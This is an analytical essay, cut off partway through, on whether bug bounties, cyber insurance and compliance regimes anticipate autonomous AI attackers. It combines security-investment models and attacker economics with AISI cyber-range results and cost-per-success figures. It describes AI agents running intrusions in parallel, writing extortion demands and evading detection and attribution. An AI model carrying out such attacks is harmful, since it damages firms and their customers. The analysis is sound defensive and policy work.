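# Do commercial security incentives anticipate attackers with autonomous AI?

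## What do firms buy when they buy security, and which attacker do they plan for?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems and their data against theft, damage and disruption. Most firms get it largely by paying for staff, software and outside testing. Three commercial pressures shape how much they buy. Some firms pay rewards to outsiders who report flaws in their software, some insure themselves against losses, and many have to meet security requirements set by customers or regulators. Each arrangement depends on assumptions about the attacker. Until recently the attacker was a person, but firms can no longer safely assume that. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a report for the Bank for International Settlements and the international body of insurance supervisors, describes AI models that find software flaws on their own, faster and on a larger scale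 than human teams.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. The patch window is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system, which stays exposed until then. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a browser and acting on the results. An AI attacker is an agent, or a group of agents, that carries out most steps of an attack, whether or not a person directs it.

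### Bounties, insurance and compliance

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities to the owner of a system. Most owners run theirs through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the owner decides which systems are in scope and how much to pay for each kind of flaw, while the platform decides who may take part and on what terms. Only the first valid report of a flaw earns anything, so a researcher can work for weeks on a bug and get nothing. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30–40% of submissions are duplicates.

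The owner is therefore buying search effort from people who have to ration it. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, surveyed about 160 bug hunters and found that 127 of them spent less than 20 hours a week on bounties (34 spent less than five). Theoretical work also treats this effort as scarce. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes the bounty as an auction with a single buyer, in which the reward rises over time because each new bug is harder to find than the last. In Oyama and colleagues' model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws, and each side's search cost grows with the square of its effort, so twice the searching costs four times as much. That assumption fits people, who get tired, much better than it fits software that an attacker can copy.

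An owner who offers a decent reward for reported vulnerabilities and receives few reports may conclude that the system is hard to break. That conclusion holds only if attackers have as little time as researchers do, and only within the programme's scope. Google's reward rules exclude Google-branded services hosted by partners, and exclude newly acquired companies for six months. Google cannot authorise tests on somebody else's servers, but intruders can attack them without authorisation. The size of the reward is also a poor guide to how secure a system is. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that bounty prices in general measure neither the full value of a vulnerability nor the cost of finding and validating one.

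Cyber insurance covers a firm's losses when computer systems are attacked or fail. It pays for the firm's own costs, such as lost income, data recovery, investigators and sometimes a ransom, and for claims that others bring against the firm after a breach. Currat and colleagues put worldwide premiums at $15.3 billion in 2024 and estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the economic losses from cyber incidents.

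Insurers decide whom to cover and at what price using questionnaires, external scans of the applicant's systems, and whatever claims history they have. Traditional actuarial methods assume that the distribution of losses stays stable from year to year. Insurers who price this way are planning for criminals who will do next year roughly what they did this year, to roughly as many firms. Insurers know that this assumption is unreliable. As Currat and colleagues explain, cyber risk is less stable than those methods require, and the industry has moved towards scenario models partly because its loss data are thin. Claims and price data are needed to tell whether current premiums reflect AI attackers.

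A compliance regime is a set of security requirements that a firm must show it meets, under a law, a contract or the rules of an industry body. Examples include the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms and New York's cybersecurity rules for the same sector. The firm often pays its own examiner and gets evidence that lets it operate, win a contract or satisfy a regulator. Where examinations are periodic, the certificate describes the system on the day it was examined, and everyone relies on it until the next examination. That is adequate against an intruder slow enough that a periodic check will either detect the intruder or get the weakness fixed before it is exploited.

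The three instruments also depend on one another. Insurers use published security standards in place of the claims data they lack, and Currat and colleagues warn that this can turn a standard into a de facto minimum and push many insurers towards the same list of controls. If the people who wrote the standard had the wrong attacker in mind, insurers repeat that mistake when they set premiums.

No contract explicitly describes these attackers. They are inferences from how the money moves, and a particular insurer or auditor may well have a more current view of them than its policy or audit implies.

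### How much should a firm spend?

To see what a wrong picture costs, it helps to have a model of the right budget. The usual starting point is Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has some information to protect. Without further spending, an attack on it succeeds with probability v. If the firm spends z dollars, the probability falls to S(z,v). L is the potential loss, by which Gordon and Loeb mean the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks in the first place. The firm chooses z to maximise

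[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The bracketed term is the reduction in the chance of a breach. Multiplying it by L gives the expected loss prevented, in dollars, and subtracting z, the security spending, gives the net benefit. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar of spending lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, so the firm should stop when one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

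Take a simple form of S from one of the two families that they study, S = v/(1 + az). Here a measures the productivity of spending. With a = 0.0001, the first $10,000 cuts the chance of a breach in half. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives the best budget:

z* = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

Let L be $1 million. If v is 10%, the best spending is about $21,600, which leaves a 3.2% chance that an attack succeeds. If v is 40%, the best spending is about $53,200, which leaves a 6.3% chance. Suppose attackers have improved and raised v from 10% to 40%, but the firm still uses the old figure. Its calculation is otherwise correct, but it spends about $31,600 too little. It thinks its chance of a breach is 3.2%, when it is actually 12.6%. Its spending and expected loss total about $148,100, compared with $116,500 for a firm that uses the correct figure.

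Such a system is underpriced, meaning that it gets less protection than its owner, or society, would buy if they counted the attacks that AI makes affordable. The term also covers firms that currently buy no security. In this example, extra spending pays only when v times L exceeds $10,000. A small business with $50,000 at stake (L) and a 10% vulnerability (v) should spend nothing more, but at 40% it should spend about $4,100.

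Two other inputs to the model can become outdated in the same way. One is the chance of being attacked, which Gordon and Loeb treat as fixed and include in the loss term, L, because a firm can do little to change it. Attackers can change it, however, and cheaper attack labour would raise it even for a firm whose defences had not weakened.

The other parameter is a, which AI could raise or lower. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, extends the model to an attacker who responds. The attacker's AI both strengthens the attack and reduces what each unit of the defender's spending achieves, for example by learning to evade the firm's detection tools. The second effect grows with the defender's own investment, since there is more to erode. By contrast, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds that if either discovering flaws or repairing them becomes cheap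 enough, the defender's best choice is to invest until attacking no longer pays. In the worked example with v at 40%, halving a raises the best budget from $53,200 to $69,400, and doubling a lowers it to $39,700.

Stronger attackers do not always justify more spending. If a falls far enough (to 0.0000025 in the same example), the best budget is zero, because no dollar spent on protection prevents a dollar of loss. Gordon and Loeb found a similar result with their other family of functions, where very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. In one of their numerical cases, a firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. A firm with a flat security budget may therefore have judged, correctly, that the system can't be protected at a sensible price, so the flat budget doesn't prove that its view of attackers is out of date.

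The model's best-known result is that a firm should never spend more than about 37% (1/e) of its expected loss on security. Practitioners still use this ceiling, and Active Cyber (2026) describes the model as a widely applied benchmark for planning security investment. But Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling only for their two families of S, and for the simple form used above the limit is 25%. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) showed that the ceiling does not hold in general. It constructed functions that satisfy all the original assumptions but call for spending close to 50% of the expected loss, or arbitrarily close to 100% if one technical smoothness condition is relaxed. The 37% rule is therefore weak evidence that a budget is adequate, and it gives an outdated limit when the estimate of expected loss is outdated.

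### Why firms underspend even when they judge the risk correctly

Economists had explanations for poor security long before AI agents became a concern. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson generally expected trouble where the people who could protect a system were not the ones who would suffer if it failed. In one of his examples, disputes over cash machines, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. This was almost impossible, and banks in those countries grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks spent less on security but spent it better, and they suffered much less fraud. The size of a security budget alone is therefore a poor guide to protection.

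Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. Anderson relays the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own machine, but would be unlikely to pay $1 to stop that machine being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise concludes that externalities may lead firms to underinvest in security, and that doing so can be rational.

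The Gordon and Loeb example can hold this failure next to the problem of stale beliefs. Suppose that the breach would cost the firm $1 million and cost its customers another $1 million, which the firm will never have to repay. The best budgets are then:

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Counting only the firm's loss | Counting the customers' loss too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21,600 | $34,700 |
| 40% | $53,200 | $79,400 |

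A firm that correctly believes the figure is 10% and ignores its customers' losses spends $13,100 less than would be best for society. If the true figure rises to 40% and the firm notices, it raises its budget by $31,600, but the shortfall doubles to $26,200. Better information about attackers would not remove this externality, which becomes more expensive as attackers get stronger.

Externalities can also lead firms to spend too much on security. A firm that hardens its own systems may divert the attacker to another firm. Bono gives an informal argument that firms may therefore spend too much on private defences and too little on sharing the signals that would let them all detect an attack sooner.

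Most customers cannot tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson compares this to the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, in which half the cars are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers realize this, the price drops to $1,000. Like the seller of a good car, a software maker who spends heavily on security cannot get a price that reflects the product's quality.

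Independent evaluation, which ought to help, has made things worse in some schemes. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the laboratory. Anderson argued that vendors shop around for the most lenient laboratory, and reported that the scheme had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in.

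All of these failures would occur even if every firm knew exactly what attackers could do. Whether firms do know is a separate and newer question. Even Anderson, who thought attack was easier than defence, imagined an attacker with a day job, who could test a large product for 1,000 hours a year and find one bug. Anderson reckoned that if only 1% of bugs matter for security, the attacker would need to recruit about 100 volunteers. At 1,000 hours each, they would work about 100,000 hours a year. Twelve AI agents running continuously could do the same work if each searched as well per hour as the attacker did.

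## Why were most weak systems left alone, and what changes when attack labour is cheap?

Gordon and Loeb's model includes the probability of an attack in the size of the loss. For most people and small firms that probability has been low, so poor security has cost them little. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley (2010), a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that close to two billion people were using the internet and many neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. A later article, *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, asks, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?"

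Herley argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most users cannot have a determined attacker of their own, because even if there were two million attackers in the world, users would outnumber them 1,000 to one. He was objecting to the textbook picture of security, in which one attacker tries every possible method against one defender, who is safe only by blocking them all. That picture does not explain why most weak systems were left alone.

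### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley's explanation starts from the difference between scalable and targeted attacks. The cost of a scalable attack hardly rises with the number of victims. Phishing, the mass mailing of fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords, is an example. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, an attacker with the infrastructure in place pays hardly more to send ten million phishing emails than five million. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many victims costs twice as much.

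An attacker who spends time on each victim reaches far fewer people than a spammer with the same budget. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes that it only broke even, so it also cost $2,800. For that money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people, about 900,000 times fewer than the spammer. Personal attention does raise the success rate. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. But even with a success rate 4.5 times higher, the targeted attacker would need victims worth about 200,000 times as much each to earn as much as the spammer.

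So the targeted attacker has to pick unusually valuable victims, which is possible only if value is both concentrated and visible. If everyone had the same amount to steal, no victim would be better than another, and if attackers couldn't tell who had more, they would waste most of their hours on people with nothing worth taking. Wealth meets both conditions fairly well. It is so concentrated that, by Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have more than the average. Everyone else can have a terrible password and never be targeted, because no attacker thinks they are worth an hour's work.

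Firms have benefited in the same way. The security company Irregular calls the underlying assumption "attacker scarcity". Its *Offense at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the experts have better targets. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call firms "trailing-edge organizations" if they have old software and few security staff and are slow to fix flaws. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Murphy and Stone think many of these firms judged an attack unlikely and were right on the whole.

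### The cost of picking the wrong victim

Many attacks that work in a particular case are unprofitable across a large population, even when plenty of profitable victims exist, because the attacker has to make a profit on average, counting every target who yields nothing. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, and an attacker who learned the name could open the occasional bank account. But Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

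Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, turned this into a formula. Suppose that each attack costs C, that a viable victim yields a net gain of G, and that a fraction d of the population is viable. Attacking everyone pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 is viable, attacking everyone is profitable only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. When the gain is smaller, the attacker has to guess who is viable from outward signs such as address or job, and wrong guesses reduce the profit. The number of victims found then falls faster than the number who are viable. In one of Herley's examples, viable victims fall from 10% of the population to 1%, and the attacker's most profitable strategy finds about 24 times fewer victims because it can target only very good prospects.

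This also explains the title. Sending the first email takes a scammer almost no effort, but each reply starts a long, laborious correspondence. A story about Nigerian millions puts off sceptical people before they can waste the scammer's time.

Variety in people's vulnerabilities also protects them. Herley compares one large group of viable victims with the same people split into 20 groups, each needing a different attack. The attacker finds about one-seventeenth as many victims in the split population, although just as many people are vulnerable. In this sense, a thousand firms with different flaws were safer than if they had all shared one, however bad each flaw was.

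### The value of an attack

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI, and demonstrated several of the attacks they had in mind. Their model of a criminal's return is simple:

value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The profit per exploit is what the attacker makes from one victim after paying to turn access into money. The cost of developing the exploit comes first and is the same whether it hits ten victims or ten million, so human attackers have preferred popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one for a program with ten million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Many products and organisations were therefore too small to repay a human attacker's effort, even though they were often the worst protected.

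Suppose an attacker makes $10 from each victim. If an exploit costs $50,000 to build, the attacker needs 5,000 victims to break even, so nobody would build one for a program with 1,000 users. If the cost fell to $500, the attacker would need only 50 victims, or 5% of those users.

The formula leaves out the cost of attempts that fail, which were Herley's main concern. They matter whenever the attacker has to work on each target separately. Again for illustration, suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds. If an attempt costs $2,000, the attacker spends $20,000 for each success, and only targets worth more than that are worth trying. If it costs $100, the threshold falls to $1,000. The two parts fit together as

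value = N(pV − c) − F

where the attacker tries N targets at a cost of c each, a fraction p of the attempts succeed, each success brings in V, and F is the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Carlini and colleagues judged the models of May 2025 to be worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that thousands of easy bugs in obscure products would be enough for attackers. F may not fall as far as the price of running a model, though. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* warns that even if candidate bugs are cheap, a production exploit chain (several exploits that work reliably together) still costs more than running a model. However, an attacker may not need a chain to exploit badly maintained software.

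### Cheap, tireless and parallel

AI attackers are cheap, they do not tire, and many can run at once. Each property has a different effect on who gets attacked, but people who warn about AI attackers tend to treat the three as one.

Cheap attack labour lowers c, and usually F, so the attacker can be less choosy. If a success brings in $20,000 and each attempt costs $2,000, the attacker needs one attempt in ten to succeed to break even. At $100 an attempt, one in 200 is enough. The attacker can then work through a list of firms without knowing which of them hold anything valuable, and find out once inside. Carlini and colleagues expect models to read a victim's files and messages and pick whatever that victim would pay most to get back or keep private. A target could then be worth attacking even if its value was less concentrated and not visible from outside. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes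 a prototype that runs an extortion attack for less than a dollar in model fees, and likewise predicts that criminals will turn to smaller victims who were once unprofitable.

Cheap attack labour still costs something, however. If an agent could do the hour of research in Herley's spam example for five cents, $2,800 would reach 56,000 people instead of 386, but the spammer would still reach 6,250 times as many. An AI attacker that studies each victim is still running a targeted attack, and its costs rise with every target, so it has to limit wasted effort. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models this problem. An attacker has a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) to divide between real machines and decoys set up by defenders, and must repeatedly decide whether to continue with a machine or leave it.

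Carlini and colleagues give slightly too little weight to failed attacks. They reason that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That holds when most attempts succeed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that AI attackers need only small success rates to stay profitable. But if 1% of attempts succeed and each costs $100, an attacker profits only from targets worth more than $10,000, and many small businesses would again not be worth attacking.

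An AI agent does not tire, so it can keep retrying, and its hundredth attempt need cost no more than its first. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts on the same target will succeed 65% of the time. At $100 per attempt, the average cost of a success is still $1,000, so persistence alone does not make poorer targets worth attacking. It does make a breach much more likely for targets that were already worth attacking. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, v rises from 10% to 65% although the firm's defences have not changed.

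That result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A 10% success rate could also mean that only one firm in ten has the flaw. Ten attempts on every firm would then break into only that 10%, and each success would cost about $9,100. In *Failure got cheap* (2026), the blogger lucavauda makes a similar point about attacks that need several steps, which no number of attempts can complete if one step is impossible. lucavauda also notes that attackers can learn from failures, which improves the odds of later attempts. Real systems probably lie between these cases, and a firm can't tell from an average success rate which one it is closest to.

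The number of attempts an attacker can afford also matters when money could run out. Herley gives the example of an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 per attack and succeeds once in 1,000 attacks on average. There is about a 60% chance that the money runs out before the first success, even if the attacks would be profitable in the long run, so a sensible criminal sticks to safer prospects. At $1 per attack, the same budget buys 10,000 attempts, and the chance that they all fail drops to about 1 in 22,000.

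Running many agents at once raises N, the number of targets an attacker can work on before defenders react. Suppose a flaw becomes public, the fix takes two weeks to reach most firms, and a competent intruder needs eight hours per target. One person working eight hours every day can attack 14 firms in that time. An attacker with $100,000 can run 1,000 agents against 1,000 firms, at $100 per attempt, and finish the same day. If 10% of attempts succeed, the agents breach 100 firms, while the person breaches one or two. Most firms in the British survey did not even promise to apply fixes within two weeks.

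*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, likewise says that running agents in parallel makes very large numbers of attempts economical. Parallel attacks also weaken a protection that Herley relied on. Attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, so they warn defenders and attract rival criminals. A thousand simultaneous break-ins would attract attention too, but the warning might come after the attacker had finished. Zhuo and colleagues add that agents can vary their methods from one victim to the next, which makes them harder to detect with defences that look for known patterns. Irregular expects the first trouble inside firms to be that analysts get more alerts than they can read.

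Rival attackers can hire the same cheap labour. Herley has argued that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for all of them. In the earlier example, if competition cut the profit from $10 per victim to $2, the $500 exploit would need 250 victims instead of 50. That would discourage some attacks, but 250 is still far fewer than the 5,000 needed with the expensive exploit, and victims would suffer more attacks while the attackers competed.

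### Costs that AI does not remove

A thief who breaks into a bank account still has to get the money out. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive stolen money and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and a thief with too few mules gains nothing by stealing another million passwords. Herley therefore saw recruiting mules as the limit on the whole business, and thought this explained why stolen bank passwords sold for fractions of a penny per dollar.

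Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, avoids part of this difficulty because the victim sends the money. Carlini and colleagues consider it relatively cheap to monetise, since criminals can already get the tools to run the extortion. Somebody still has to deal with the victim and launder the payment.

How far these costs restore the old protection depends on how they grow. Take the earlier example again, with one attempt in ten succeeding, and add an illustrative cost of getting paid:

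| Cost of getting paid | Smallest worthwhile target at $2,000 per attempt | At $100 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Half of the takings | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| $5,000 per successful attack | $25,000 | $6,000 |

A launderer who takes a percentage doubles both thresholds, so cheap labour still cuts the minimum worthwhile target to a twentieth of its former size. A fixed cost per victim protects small targets much better, because no target worth less than $5,000 would be profitable even if the attack itself were free. In that case, the threshold falls only about fourfold.

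A shortage of launderers would have a stronger effect. If a gang could launder the proceeds from only 20 victims a month, it would want the 20 richest it could find, however many firms its agents could enter. Value would again have to be visible and concentrated, much as in Herley's original account, and most small firms would again be poor prospects.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor. Generative AI had spread quickly through the communities that share knowledge, but it had barely reached the later stages, where fraudsters carry out a scheme and launder the proceeds. About 72% of users took part in only one stage, and the later stages had their own specialists, who overlapped little with other groups. An attacker who uses an AI agent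 to break into systems may therefore still need someone else to launder the proceeds.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They found no market for AI services that automate cashing out. After January 2026, when forum members took up AI coding tools in large numbers, people often complained that they had finished a project with AI but could not make money from it. By mid-2026, the researchers had seen no evidence that AI had caused a major structural disruption of hacking.

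Most cybercrime already runs on ready-made scripts, and Hughes and colleagues think technical skill was only marginally important to its success. If they are right, cheap labour may change less than some people expect. Murphy and Stone infer that skilled labour was the bottleneck, because there were far more vulnerable firms than attacks, but a shortage of money launderers would produce the same pattern. Their better evidence comes from the leaked records of Conti, a ransomware group that was advertising jobs with demanding skill requirements, presumably because it had a use for more labour. The two accounts may describe different criminals, since Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join and acknowledge that closed groups and larger organisations may behave differently.

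Of the remaining limits on attackers, the labour of negotiating is the least likely to last. Much of the work is reading and writing messages, and *Ransomware 3.0* predicts that AI will write more persuasive demands by referring to a victim's own files. Some forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study had tried AI for the long conversations that romance fraud requires, with mixed results, and one warned that a complicated question reveals the use of AI. Before paying, a firm must also believe that it will get its data back, which fluent messages do not prove. The labour cost of negotiating will probably fall, but victims may still take about as long to decide, and about as many may refuse.

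The risk of arrest acts as a fixed cost per victim. Suppose each victim has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading the police to the attacker, who would pay $5 million to avoid prison. That adds $5,000 to the cost of each success, as in the last row of the table. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce the chance of being caught. Investigators often identify attackers by human traces, such as reused malware, working hours and coding habits, and an agent that writes new tools and works around the clock leaves fewer of them. If the chance fell to 1 in 10,000, the added cost would be $500, and the threshold at $100 per attempt would fall from $6,000 to $1,500. However, Hughes and colleagues note that the police can watch for criminals on commercial chatbots. An attacker can avoid that by running an openly available model on private machines.

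Large campaigns also carry a greater risk of provoking a government, because a gang attacking 1,000 firms at once knows less about each one. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to shortages that the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause. Murphy and Stone doubt that this risk will hold attackers back, because those who can't estimate the damage beforehand can't reliably avoid it, and a larger number of attackers would find it harder to agree on restraint.

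These costs do little to stop an attacker who isn't after money. A spy or saboteur has no ransom to launder, and Herley observes that many such attackers need only to gain access. Even when an attacker demands payment, the income can be tiny compared with the harm. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, while its victims paid only about $250,000. A firm that judged its risk by what criminals could earn from attacking it would have missed nearly all of that damage.

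## What can AI attackers do now, and what does an attack cost?

The examples so far assumed that an AI attacker pays about $100 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten. Measured figures now exist, although most come from simulated networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has published the fullest series. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack on its own, planning each step and recovering from failures.

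### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first corporate range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack route that AISI planted. Completing the route takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network, as if someone had already broken in. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

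AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, at the start of that period, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at the end. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which takes money but no skill, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The best run completed 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

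These results soon went out of date. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, but could not finish Cooling Tower. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

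Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so chance alone could explain the improvement from three to six. Chance is less likely to explain the whole rise since 2024.

### How quickly do the models improve?

AISI also tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. The tasks are shorter, self-contained problems, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

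In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of roughly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and AISI could no longer measure their horizons with its test. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI had no task longer than 12 hours.

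These estimates are uncertain, partly because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. But the doubling time before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A separate study by Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

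The Lyptus study also shows how much a horizon depends on spending on tokens. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. It acknowledges that this limit, which an attacker has no reason to accept, understates what the new models can do.

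### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

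GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, attempted Zero Energy 12 times and succeeded every time. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had 11 completed runs, and every one was a success. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never solved the range. The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

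Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of AISI's test. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but were effectively already inside, so the test shows little about breaking in from the internet. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The lack of users partly helped the defender, because an attacker can trick people into giving up their passwords. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on this range when it published, so there is no comparable figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

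### Cost per success

The expected cost of a successful attack is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Opus 4.6's attempts on The Last Ones range were cheap, at about $85 for a 100-million-token run, but none finished the range, so its cost per success there can't be calculated.

Bowley calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that when Mythos Preview first finished the range, a penetration tester, someone firms hire to break into their own systems, would still have been cheaper. Bowley took the $80 that AISI's paper gives for the best Opus 4.6 run, multiplied it by five because Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and added more for the extra tokens the later steps would probably need. That came to about $880 per run, or at least $2,900 per success. An expert working for 14 hours at British rates of $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to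 $2,625, and Bowley assumed the expert would succeed on the first try.

The $880 estimate is probably too high. AISI stopped every run at 100 million tokens, which the Opus run had already used, so harder steps could not have added to the total. Five times $85 is $425 per run, or about $1,420 per success at a success rate of three in ten (somewhat more if the harder steps used a more expensive mix of tokens). AISI's announcement put the human time at 20 hours, not the 14 in its paper, and 20 hours at Bowley's rates would cost $2,500 to $3,800. But the three-in-ten success rate is so uncertain that $425 per run could mean anything from $650 to $6,400 per success, so in April either the AI or the human could have been cheaper.

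It is much less close now:

| Attacker and range | Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, The Last Ones (Bowley's estimate) | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,930 |
| The same, with the token limit applied | $425 | 3 of 10 | $1,420 |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May, The Last Ones | $425 | 6 of 10 | $710 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 | 12 of 12 | $168 |
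| Human expert, The Last Ones, 14 hours | $1,750–2,625 | assumed certain | $1,750–2,625 |

The Astra costs are medians from Constantin, so a few expensive runs could make the average higher. The cheapest run cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts. It may still fail sometimes, but a true success rate below about 78% is unlikely, and at 78% the cost per success would still be only $215.

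AISI has not said how long an expert would need for Zero Energy. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys between 53 and 81 minutes of an expert's time. If Zero Energy, the harder range, took an expert only as long as The Last Ones, the expert would cost at least ten times as much as the model. But GPT-6.2 Astra is not obviously faster than an expert. Its median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The attacker gains a low price and the ability to run many attacks at once.

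The one-off cost of developing an exploit can now also be measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. These fixes show an attacker where the flaw is, so finding and exploiting an unknown flaw could cost much more.

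### Alarms and defenders

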